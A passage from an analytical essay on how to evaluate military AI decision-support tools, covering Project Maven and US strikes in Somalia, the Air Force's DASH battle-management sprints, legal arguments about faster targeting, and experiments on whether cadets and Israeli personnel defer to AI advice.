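The rules for strikes changed too. In March 2017, President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty that a strike would not injure or kill civilians (The Intercept, 2020). The "before" period contains about fifteen months under the strict rule and nine under the looser one, while the "after" period falls entirely under the looser one. Shabibi also mentions that officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and that the military made more use of private contractors. Looser rules would by themselves tend to produce more strikes and more harm per strike. Splitting the earlier period at March 2017 would help separate their effect from the software's. If the share of harmful strikes had already risen by autumn 2017, the software could not have caused that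 rise.

Reporting may have changed as well. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, according to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*. If monitors in 2019 found deaths that would have gone unrecorded in 2016, harm would seem to have risen even if it hadn't. The same Airwars page gives a minimum of 91 civilian deaths since 2007, counting only incidents with fair sources or US confirmation. The investigation's minimum for four of those years alone is 104, so it presumably includes incidents with weaker sources or uses revised records. Official counts may instead understate the harm. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that looser targeting standards could lead the military to count more dead civilians as combatants.

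The choice of end date also matters. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* cites an Airwars report of a 75 percent fall in air strikes harming civilians, especially in Somalia, after the pandemic began in 2020. The fall came after Maven's arrival, but timing alone doesn't show that Maven caused it or the earlier rise.

Some of the "after" strikes may not have used the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, recounts that special operators in Somalia found Maven useless at first and disconnected it. A contractor later helped them get some use from it, but more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong. An unknown number of the 153 strikes therefore had no help from AI, so a before-and-after comparison would understate any effect, good or bad.

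Shabibi's stated conclusion still holds, because the figures don't support the claim that Maven reduced harm. They also don't support Palantir's claim, made in response to the investigation, that its technology is critical to the protection of civilians. But the headline suggests more than the data can show. The figures could have been the same if the software made strikes more dangerous, if it made them slightly safer while the rules made them more dangerous, or if it was mostly unused.

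### A comparison that would isolate the software

Ideally, the Pentagon would have chosen at random which units received Maven first. Units with and without it would then have worked under the same rules in the same months, and any difference in their results too large to be due to chance would have come from the software.

Without a lottery, an evaluator can still use a staggered introduction. Suppose the share of strikes that harm civilians rises from 14 to 21 percent at bases that received Maven, and from 14 to 19 percent over the same months at similar bases that didn't. Looser rules or a fiercer enemy could explain the five-point rise common to both groups. The other two points are an estimate of Maven's effect, assuming the share would have risen equally in both groups without it. That assumption would be doubtful if the busiest bases got the software first.

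Kraus reports that Maven had reached over 60 sites in 2018, so the military may hold suitable records. The Iran campaign offers hardly any strikes made without AI support to compare against. But the Pentagon could still release each new model to some units a few months before others, which would show at least whether the new model did better than the old one.

Such a study needs about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical test, a fall from 20 to 15 percent in the share of strikes that harm civilians. The Somalia data contain 217 strikes in total. The study should also start from the proposed targets and follow what happened to each one. If the software led officers to refuse the most dangerous proposals, a record of completed strikes would leave out those refusals.

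### Accuracy, speed and staffing

Identification accuracy is easier to measure than harm, but the public figures are old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Livingstone cites, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility.

Performance also depends on the landscape. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where people appeared against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Livingstone describes an experimental Air Force system, separate from Maven, that was right about 25 percent of the time in 2021 with a confidence score of 90 percent. Its calibration penalty is (0.9 − 0.25)², or 0.42, about ten times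 the penalty for the system that was right 70 percent of the time with the same confidence score.

Although Maven scored 60 percent and analysts scored 84, using it could improve or worsen their results, depending on how the unit divides the work. Suppose the figures mean that out of 100 vehicles, the software finds 60 and an analyst finds 84. If both search all the video and their misses are independent, together they find about 94. If the analyst sees only what the software has flagged, they find about 50. Counting only the vehicles found also leaves out false alarms, which matter more to civilians whose vehicles could be mistaken for targets.

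No newer comparison with numbers seems to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has developed Maven's vision models, says on an undated page, *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, that it has helped military commands, aiming to make the models "meet or exceed" human performance, but it gives no figures. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024, which is plausible given how fast AI has advanced. The 60 percent figure is therefore a poor guide to what Maven can do in late 2026.

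Far more figures exist for speed and staffing than for the results of strikes. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, which CSIS quotes, assessed exercises that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024. It reports that the corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had then made it five times faster again. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's figures for the increase from language models, from around 1,000 targets a day to 5,000.

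With five times as many targets, the number of wrong targets stays the same only if the error rate falls to a fifth of what it was, for example from 0.5 percent to 0.1 percent. The speed figures don't include error rates, so outsiders can't tell whether the rate fell that far. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", pointing to features that let people validate the software's labels, but people may not have time to use those features well. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* describes a possible rate of 1,000 targets an hour. At that rate, a team of 20 would have 72 seconds of one person's time for each target.

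### More destruction without an unlawful strike

Yahli Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, legal scholars at the University of Haifa and the Hebrew University, argue that faster targeting can greatly increase destruction even if every target is correct and every strike lawful. Shereshevsky (2026) sets out the argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

Humanitarian law never obliges a force to attack, and forces leave many lawful targets alone for moral or practical reasons, or because they lack the staff to find them. Destruction has therefore usually stayed well below what the law would allow. AI-DSS remove much of the limit that staff shortages place on finding targets. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could generate 50 a day.

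At that pace, the system produces 18,250 targets a year. Suppose commanders attack all of them, each strike is expected to kill one civilian, and a reasonable commander could accept that for each target. Expected civilian deaths then rise from 100 a year to 18,250. Every strike may still pass the legal test, use the best weapon available, and rest on reasons that can be checked. Deaths per strike, the measure in the last row of the Somalia table, also stay the same, so the increase is visible only in the total number of deaths.

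Commanders tend to attack the most valuable targets first, so the ten-thousandth target probably offers less military advantage than the tenth, and a civilian death that would be proportionate in the tenth strike may be excessive in the ten-thousandth. The proportionality rule could therefore limit some of the cumulative harm, but only if commanders actually lower their estimate of the advantage as they work down the list. The rule also does little about strikes that are expected to kill nobody. An army could lawfully destroy 500 empty houses that fighters had used as firing positions, one at a time, and leave a district's residents with nowhere to live.

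Shereshevsky suggests that the law might presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or permit such strikes only against high-value targets. A per-strike threshold would not solve the problem, since a limit of one death per strike would still allow all 18,250 deaths in the example. Restricting strikes to high-value targets would reduce their number, but Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high value" is hard to define. Tighter limits could also encourage the defending side to place more fighters among civilians.

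### Who sets the tempo

Commanders and governments, not the software, decide how many targets to strike and how long to spend on each. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Manson says that people have to decide what they want AI to do, and that if they want only speed and scale, they will strike more targets and may cause more casualties.

The history of US strikes in Somalia supports the reply, because the number of strikes followed changes of president much more closely than it followed the spread of Maven. According to DeCamp's figures in Common Dreams, the United States launched 48 strikes there in Obama's eight years, 63 in 2019 alone under Trump, and 51 in Biden's four years. The pace of strikes fell under Biden even as Maven spread through the US military. It rose again after Trump returned to office, to at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the start of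 December.

But 104 strikes in eleven months is about two a week, and a staff without AI could easily find that many targets. We can't learn from Somalia what happens when commanders want more targets than their analysts can supply, as they apparently did in Iran. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets there in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Commanders chose that pace, but if CSIS is right, they could not have done so without the software.

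Shereshevsky presents the argument about restraint as theory and leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would destroy much less without these tools or would attack as much as their human staff could manage. An armed force's own records could help answer this question. If hundreds of approved targets went unattacked because missiles ran short or a commander saw no need, a longer list would have changed little. But if crews struck targets almost as fast as analysts approved them, the supply of targets limited the pace of strikes, and faster software would have increased it.

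## Whether trials show better decisions or only faster ones

In a trial, unlike in Somalia, the organisers can keep the rules and the enemy the same while they add or remove the software. The largest public series of such trials is the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each two-week sprint, companies and military programmers build prototype tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Crews try the tools in simulated combat. Nearly all the published figures come from Air Force press releases and interviews with the officers in charge.

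### The Air Force's sprints

The first sprint, in April 2025, used a tool that suggested what to do with each thing on the map, such as attacking an enemy tank or rescuing or resupplying a stranded friendly unit. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making 'seven-fold' in Air Force experiment* reports that a mixed American and Canadian staff went through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. Average decision time fell to about a seventh. AFCEA's *Air Force Accelerates Battlefield Decisions With Human-Machine Teaming* reports that the software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

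Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the sprint, said it showed that machine support can improve decision quality. But the figures suggest that the staff made more decisions of about the same quality. If "on par" refers to the error rate, they produced three times as many valid solutions and about three times as many wrong ones. The staff had also completed a full practice run before they got the AI, which could account for some of the gain in speed.

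In the second sprint, in the summer of 2025, six industry teams and one military team built tools to choose the best available weapon for a target. Developers first watched crews do this without machines. The final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of crews' work with and without the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported recommendations in under ten seconds and 30 times more options than human-only teams produced. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The tools were about as accurate as the humans, and in one case a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

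DASH 3 began that September, again with seven teams, and British operators joined the Americans and Canadians. The task was now to produce whole courses of action (COAs), such as moving aircraft whose home base had been damaged or protecting a disabled Navy vessel. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 percent of the humans' plans. The humans took about 19 minutes, and the tools took less than a minute.

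In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three functions in one experiment, called MASH. One company's tool proposed actions, another's matched weapons to them and a third's built the full plan. In *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*, Henley quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier and could now do five or six in the same time, though the team had also had an extra week of practice. The operators also evaluated the tools, while developers sat behind them and made changes in response, so the operators were judging software they had helped to shape. Two months later, Colonel John Ohlund, Cannon's successor, said the data analysis was still going on, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

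*DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley, September 2026) describes a further sprint that added real-time scoring. Software assessed the crew's runs with and without the vendors' tools and showed everyone "process execution metrics" for each trial. Henley doesn't define these metrics, but the name suggests measures such as how long each step took. Ohlund said the problems had no perfect answer and forced the crew to weigh trade-offs. Process metrics can show how quickly the crew did that but little about how well, and Henley gives no figures for decision quality.

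### Ninety invalid options per problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. At 70 percent validity, 90 of them would be invalid, and at 90 percent, 30 would be. This is only an illustration, because the Department of War does not say whether the 70 percent tool was one of the two prolific ones. An officer who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to review all 300.

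In practice, an officer would look at the first few options and pick one, so the important figure is how often that option is valid. The Air Force has not published that figure.

Whether faster planning produces better decisions depends on how easy the bad options are to spot. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave reporters a franker account of DASH 2 than the press release had. A tool produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, but he said the machine's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude cites a plan that used a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that subtle errors like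 this are harder to catch and take more expertise to correct.

Suppose a tool offers 100 options, of which 30 are invalid, and an officer spots 24 of the 30. The officer accepts the other 6 along with the 70 valid options, so about 8 percent of the accepted options are invalid. The developers then correct the 20 most obvious errors. The remaining 10 are subtle, and the officer spots only 4 of them, accepting 6 invalid options along with 90 valid ones. The tool's error rate has fallen from 30 percent to 10 percent, but the share of accepted options that are invalid has fallen only from about 8 percent to about 6 percent.

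Checking plans also takes time. Breaking Defense calculated from Claude's figures that the tool was 400 times faster per plan. But the eight seconds covered only generating the plans, whereas the operators presumably spent some of their 16 minutes thinking about whether theirs would work. If checking takes one minute per plan, the ten machine plans take just over ten minutes in all. The tool is still faster and yields more plans, but its advantage is far smaller.

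*Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes CADET, an older Army planning program that turned a commander's sketch into a detailed plan of up to 500 actions in about 20 seconds on a laptop. The user then typically needed 5 to 30 minutes to reach a satisfactory version, at least 15 times as long as the computer had taken.

Two other details of DASH 2 call for caution. Ten plans is about three times as many as three, not 30 times, so Claude's figures and those in the press release must be counts of different things or refer to different tools. Also, somebody identified the adjustment that "would have" raised validity above 90 percent after seeing which answers were wrong, so it would have to be tested on new problems to show whether it works in general.

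Claude did not present any of this as a scandal. The teams had two weeks, and Claude said that a system for real use would take longer to build. The sprints seem to be a good way to develop software quickly, but it is a problem when people cite their scores as evidence that decisions have improved.

### What makes a course of action valid

US joint doctrine, the planning guidance shared by all the military services, has five tests that a course of action (COA) must pass before a staff spends time on it.

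| Test | What planners ask | A plan that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate | Would it accomplish the mission within the commander's guidance? | The strike reaches the rocket launcher after it has fired. |
| Feasible | Can the force do it with the time, space and resources it has? | The only available weapon can't see through the cloud. |
| Acceptable | Is the advantage worth the cost and the risk? | The force expects to lose four aircraft to destroy one truck. |
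| Distinguishable | Does it differ enough from the other plans? | It is the same strike with an identical aircraft. |
| Complete | Does it set out who does what, where, when and how? | It sends bombers but names no tanker to refuel them. |

The Air Force has not published its criteria for "viable and tactically valid", so any match with these tests is a guess. "Viable" sounds like feasible. "Tactically valid" could mean adequate, or only that the plan follows accepted tactics. Neither term clearly covers acceptability, which depends most on the commander's judgement and includes whether a plan is lawful, so a plan could be viable and tactically valid even if no commander would approve it.

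It is also unclear how complete the plans were. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, told Henley that some of the AI outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. If graders passed plans like these, a plan could count as viable with about a fifth of the work still to do.

The fourth test concerns how the plans differ from each other, so graders cannot apply it to one plan at a time. It matters most when a trial counts options. Five similar aircraft, six weapons and ten launch times make 300 combinations, but a commander might see only two or three real choices among them. Thirty times more options may therefore give the commander very little extra choice.

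Like the legal standard, the five tests set only a minimum. Planners use them to reject bad COAs, then compare the rest, usually by playing each one out against the enemy's likely moves. A validity score measures only whether a COA passes the tests, not how it compares with the others.

A commander also doesn't carry out every plan. Suppose a crew writes three plans, each with an independent 48 percent chance of being valid. The chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.52³, or about 86 percent. If each plan has a 97 percent chance instead, that figure rises to almost 100 percent. The 49-point gap between the plans therefore shrinks to a 14-point gap between the decisions if the commander can recognise a valid plan, but stays at 49 points if the commander can't and picks at random. How well people can tell good plans from bad ones thus matters about as much as how good the plans are.

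### Ninety-seven percent against forty-eight

Ohlund acknowledged limits to the DASH 3 comparison in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber operations and the sea. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. To avoid classified data, the organisers used stand-ins for real performance figures, so the crews couldn't rely on numbers they knew from work.

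The human crews and the machines received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including spreadsheets of missiles and jammers. The crews often forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company behind the tool that scored 97 percent had reworked every spreadsheet and translated all the narrative text into a form its software could use. The tool's time of under a minute doesn't include that work. The crews might have scored more than 48 percent if someone had tidied the briefing for them.

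A good reply to some of these objections is that war also presents tired people with unfamiliar problems and too much to read, so software that retains all 20 pages is useful. DASH 3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can outperform a stressed crew on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about an experienced crew working with its own aircraft and data.

The 97 percent also belongs to the best of seven teams' tools, while the 48 percent seems to describe the human operators as a whole. Picking the top scorer inflates the result. If seven tools each had a true validity of 75 percent, and graders marked 20 plans from each, the best score would average about 87 percent through luck alone. Luck can't plausibly explain a gap as wide as 48 to 97 percent. But a force buying one of these tools needs to know the scores of the median tool and the best crew, and the Air Force has published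 neither.

It has also not said who graded the plans, whether the graders knew which plans came from machines, or how often two graders agreed. A grader who knows a plan came from a machine may score it higher out of enthusiasm or lower out of suspicion.

Weather, which caused the bad plan in Claude's example, had only a limited part in the next test, DASH 3. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosted the sprints, called it a key focus in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, but Ohlund told Henley that it was not a primary focus. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield or a delay. These effects differ from a cloud blocking a sensor's view, so the 97 percent figure may not show whether the tools had stopped making the mistake that DASH 2 exposed.

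Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can execute.

### Good choices and simulated victories

Researchers can also compare plans without graders by simulating each one and seeing which side wins. *COA-GPT* (2024) did this with plans from a language model. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the system and simulated each plan ten times to reduce some of the effect of luck. The best version, which had received human feedback, scored 3.4 percent below a human expert on average, though the expert's results varied more. The expert could also keep giving orders throughout the battle, so the expert's score reflected many later decisions as well as a plan. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, but a test of a newer one would still have to account for this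 difference.

Playing out a plan measures mission effectiveness rather than decision quality. Researchers tried to separate the two in an experiment with RoboFlag, a simulated contest in which each operator directs a team of robots. They varied how uncertain the environment was and how much the operator knew about the opponent's strategies, testing every combination. They recorded each mission's outcome and separately judged decision quality by the tactics the operator assigned to the robots. They also counted how many times the operator gave the robots new orders and assessed whether those orders were appropriate.

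Recording wins and tactical choices separately helps show whether a lower win rate reflects worse decisions. Suppose operators win 70 percent of missions in the predictable setting and 50 percent in the uncertain one, but choose suitable tactics equally often in both. Someone who saw only the wins would conclude that uncertainty had made the operators worse.

A study from West Point, the US Army's academy, shows how poorly a simulated result can reflect the decisions it is meant to assess. The Army had no validated way to assess decision aids in an operational setting, so Mitchell, Sheffield and colleagues set out to develop one in *An Analytic Framework for Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Assistive Automation*. They consulted 32 military and civilian experts and had the objectives compared in pairs to determine how much weight each should get. If avoiding losses is three times as important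 as saving time, and these are the only objectives, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The mission's score is the weighted sum of its results on each objective.

They then simulated a battalion clearing a village, 30 times without an AI advantage and 30 times with one. The simulation could not easily run a real AI tool, so they represented its benefits by raising the battalion's top speed from 4.15 to 88.99 kilometres an hour and adding reconnaissance by one company and more support from another. The mean score rose from 39.6 to 43.7, but the median fell from 39.9 to 39.7. Average losses fell from 238 to 233, and the average number of enemies killed from 112 to 106.

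Mitchell and colleagues conclude that AI decision aids generally improved mission effectiveness in their scenario. A safer conclusion is that moving up to 21 times faster, with better reconnaissance, helped slightly. They assumed that the aid would make the force faster and better informed, which is what a trial should test. Their framework is more useful than this first result because it requires evaluators to state what they value before they see the scores, and it could use data from a real tool once a simulation can run one.

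### A trial that could settle the question

The old tests of CADET already used much of a better design. *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* (2016) describes one in which nine serving officers, mostly colonels and lieutenant colonels, graded plans for five brigade attacks taken from Army exercises. Some plans came from a human staff and others from CADET. The experimenters formatted all the plans alike to hide their origin and assigned them to judges at random. Both sets of plans received essentially the same grades, though CADET's took about 20 minutes each and the staff's about 16 person-hours. With so few judges and scenarios, the test could have missed a modest difference in quality. CADET is also now decades out of date, but this is still better evidence about quality than DASH has produced.

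A modern version would judge only the plan each crew finally chose, leaving out the hundreds of options nobody used. It would measure the time until the commander approved that plan, including the time spent checking. Half the crews would use the tool first and half would use it second, and each problem would appear equally often with and without it, so that practice could not favour the tool as it may have done in DASH 1.

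The trial would need to measure speed and quality separately. In one set of problems, every crew would get the same 20 minutes. If the crews with the tool chose better plans, the tool would have improved their decisions. In another set, crews would work until they were satisfied, which would show how much time the tool saves. Faster decisions can help even if they are no better, since a sound plan is useless once the launcher has driven away. But a commander should know which benefit the tool provides.

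The developers would hand over a finished version before seeing any of the test problems. Evaluators should include both routine and strange problems, plant faults such as cloud over the target or a report that is two days old, and count how many faults remain in the chosen plan. Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-management programmes, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for starting with narrow uses, where people still have a good intuition of what the answer should look like. Planted faults would show where that intuition fails.

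At least two graders who had no part in building the tools would mark each plan without knowing where it came from. They would apply the five doctrinal tests separately and then rank the plans that passed, using only what the crew could have known. Simulating each plan many times would give a second score, kept separate from the first as in the RoboFlag experiment. The organisers would publish the criteria in advance and the results of every tool and every crew afterwards. Under a framework from IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, evaluators should also assess the person's training, workload and fatigue, the machine's knowledge and sensors, and the interaction between the two, so that they can find out why a team failed.

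The trial would have to be larger than a sprint. If crews choose a valid plan 60 percent of the time without the tool and 75 percent with it, the trial would need about 150 chosen plans in each condition to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, assuming the plans are independent. Thirty crews could supply them by each solving five problems with the tool and five without it. But plans from the same crew tend to resemble one another, so the exact number would depend on how much crews differ. With 20 plans in each condition, the chance of detecting the difference would be about one in six.

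It should also test the systems that forces actually use. In June 2025 the squadron that hosts DASH ran a four-day exercise with software developed under the Maven Smart System. The journalist Zita Ballinger Fletcher reported that observers compared the AI's recommendations with the assessments of experienced personnel, and that the organisers used the more accurate human information to refine the algorithms. Somebody must have had a way to decide which assessments were more accurate. A count of how often the humans were right and Maven wrong, and the other way round, would be better evidence of decision quality than any of the speed figures.

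The Air Force has since built one of the harder parts, software that connects different vendors' tools to a single interface. Its research laboratory wrote the software for the 2026 experiments so that crews see the same screens whichever company's program is running. Evaluators could use it to switch tools between problems, or to substitute a version with a known fault, without the crew knowing.

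## Whether users weigh the advice or defer to it

Secretly replacing a crew's tool with a faulty one would test whether they catch bad advice. A person can make the final decision without judging the advice, so the armed forces' usual assurance that a person has the last word doesn't show that users would catch it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, quote one such assurance from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that cognitive bias, system error and speed can all distort human oversight. Critics made a similar point at a Washington hearing reported by Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

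Shereshevsky objects that legal scholars keep claiming, without any evidence, that people rubber-stamp targets suggested by AI. Other research suggests that people facing high-risk decisions are often reluctant to rely on a machine. Until recently, hardly anyone had tested this on soldiers.

### Why the agreement rate is not enough

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) sorts each decision by whether the advice was correct and whether the person followed it.

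| | Correct advice | Incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Followed** | Correct use | Automation bias |
| **Rejected** | Algorithm aversion | Correct rejection |

How often officers agree with a system doesn't show how well they decide. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations to strike, of which 90 are correct and 10 are wrong. One officer accepts the 90 correct ones and rejects the rest. A second accepts all 10 wrong ones and 80 of the correct ones. Both agree with the system 90 percent of the time, but the first makes 100 right decisions and the second only 80. A third officer approves everything without looking and makes 90 right decisions, more than the second.

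Evaluators can measure whether an officer weighs the advice by comparing how often the officer accepts correct and incorrect recommendations. If the two rates are the same, the officer's refusals are no better than random ones. An officer with perfect judgment would accept all of the correct recommendations and none of the incorrect ones, while an officer who accepts every recommendation adds nothing to the system. Calculating these rates requires knowing which recommendations were correct.

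An officer may also agree with a recommendation because they would have reached the same conclusion alone. Researchers can separate agreement from deference by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice, as Kahn and colleagues did.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues asked 236 West Point cadets to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or enemy by comparing the wings and tail with a guide. Two of the researchers had given the same task to 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022, and the team compared the cadets with the 702 of those adults who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

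Participants completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After each answer, a message usually offered a second opinion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

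In some of the harder rounds, one identifying feature was completely hidden, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues therefore counted mistakes only in the easier rounds with AI advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
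| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |

The table's two figures for following wrong advice have different denominators. The cadets' 516 rounds include those in which the advice was right, when nobody could make this mistake. If about half the advice was wrong, the cadets made their 20 mistakes in roughly 258 rounds (7.8 percent), and the civilians made their 143 in roughly 796 (18.0 percent). The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 percent come from a regression that includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice accuracy, background in AI and beliefs about AI. They are the better guide to how often people follow a system when it is wrong.

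The figures for rejecting correct advice look less reliable. If the cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, the 229 recorded rejections would be 89 percent of them. But with only two possible answers, people can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. The cadets' first answer would have been wrong in about 59 of these rounds if they were as accurate as in practice, and in only about 129 even if they had guessed. The count of 229 therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet was right from the start and kept the answer. The civilians' count has the same problem.

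Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. The counts don't support that conclusion if users agreed with the advice in most of the cases counted as rejections. Kahn and colleagues do acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

A rough recalculation is more favorable to the cadets and suggests that they were weighing the advice. They switched to correct advice in about 29 of the 59 rounds (about half) in which they had probably started with the wrong answer, and to incorrect advice in 20 of the 199 or so (about a tenth) in which they had probably started with the right one. By the same calculation, the civilians accepted correction about 20 percent of the time and gave up a right answer about 35 percent of the time, so there is no sign that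 they could tell good advice from bad. These estimates assume that people were as accurate in the timed rounds as during practice, which may be wrong.

Across all rounds, the cadets changed their answers about as often for a human analyst (6.1 percent) as for an AI (6.5 percent). They changed them nearly twice as often for a source described as extensively tested (8.5 percent) as for one that wasn't (4.6 percent), while the description made almost no difference to the civilians. Giving more weight to a well-tested source is generally sensible, but it couldn't have helped in this experiment because the experimenters made both kinds of source wrong equally often.

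### How far the cadet result reaches

The civilians scored 52 percent during practice, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have some reason to take advice, so part of what Kahn and colleagues count as automation bias among civilians may be a reasonable response to being unsure. However, the gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice accuracy.

The surveys were also three years apart, which may explain some of the cadets' advantage. Kahn and colleagues argue that the task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But the comparison group consisted of university-educated people aged 25 or under, who probably took up chatbots faster than the average person. Kahn and colleagues accept that they can't show that West Point's training caused the cadets' advantage.

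The 236 participants were also cadets rather than serving officers. They were fewer than half of those invited, and each received a tiny amount of course credit. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. In targeting, that could mean failing to call off an attack on a house because no warning about civilians appeared.

Recording a first answer strengthens the experiment but makes it less like real targeting. People who have committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, whereas an officer using a targeting system often sees the recommendation before forming a view. The experiment may therefore understate deference.

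The advice was also much worse than any armed force would knowingly accept. With two possible answers, advice that is wrong half the time is no better than a coin toss, and a cadet who was right 77 percent of the time would have done best to ignore it. Ignoring the advice would be a mistake if the system were right 95 percent of the time. However, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

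### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came closer to a real targeting decision in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published online in July. They built a detailed replica of an AI-DSS used in military targeting and ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants decided whether to approve simulated strikes using intelligence from either the AI or human analysts. According to the project's University of Haifa web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers wanted to test whether people defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human assessments because they worry about AI's limits and about who is accountable for its errors.

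Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially when the expected civilian harm was high. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the data behind the recommendation. According to the abstract, reproduced in security researcher Bruce Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), such explanations reduced aversion to the algorithm and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Shereshevsky goes slightly further, writing that more detailed information eliminated the gap between the groups.

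This is the best evidence so far against the idea that soldiers automatically trust a machine more than a colleague, but it doesn't show that they check the machine's work. For example, if participants had approved 95 percent of strikes based on human intelligence and 85 percent of those based on AI, they would have been less willing to act on AI but would still have approved most of the strikes based on it.

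Approval rates by source also can't fill in the four cells, because they don't show which approvals were correct. Approving fewer of the AI's targets than the analysts' was good judgement if the AI was less reliable, and counts as algorithm aversion only if the AI was at least as reliable.

The result on explanations has the same problem. Suppose an explanation raises approval of AI targets from 60 to 75 percent. If approval rises equally for correct and incorrect targets, the explanation has made people more trusting without making them better judges. If approval of correct targets rises to 80 percent and approval of incorrect ones falls to 40, it has made people much better at telling them apart. A smaller gap between AI and human sources could reflect either result.

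According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the paper also reports that men, political conservatives and people with stronger feelings of revenge towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, some of the variation in approvals was unrelated to the quality of the intelligence, whether it came from a human or an AI.

### Labels that made no detectable difference

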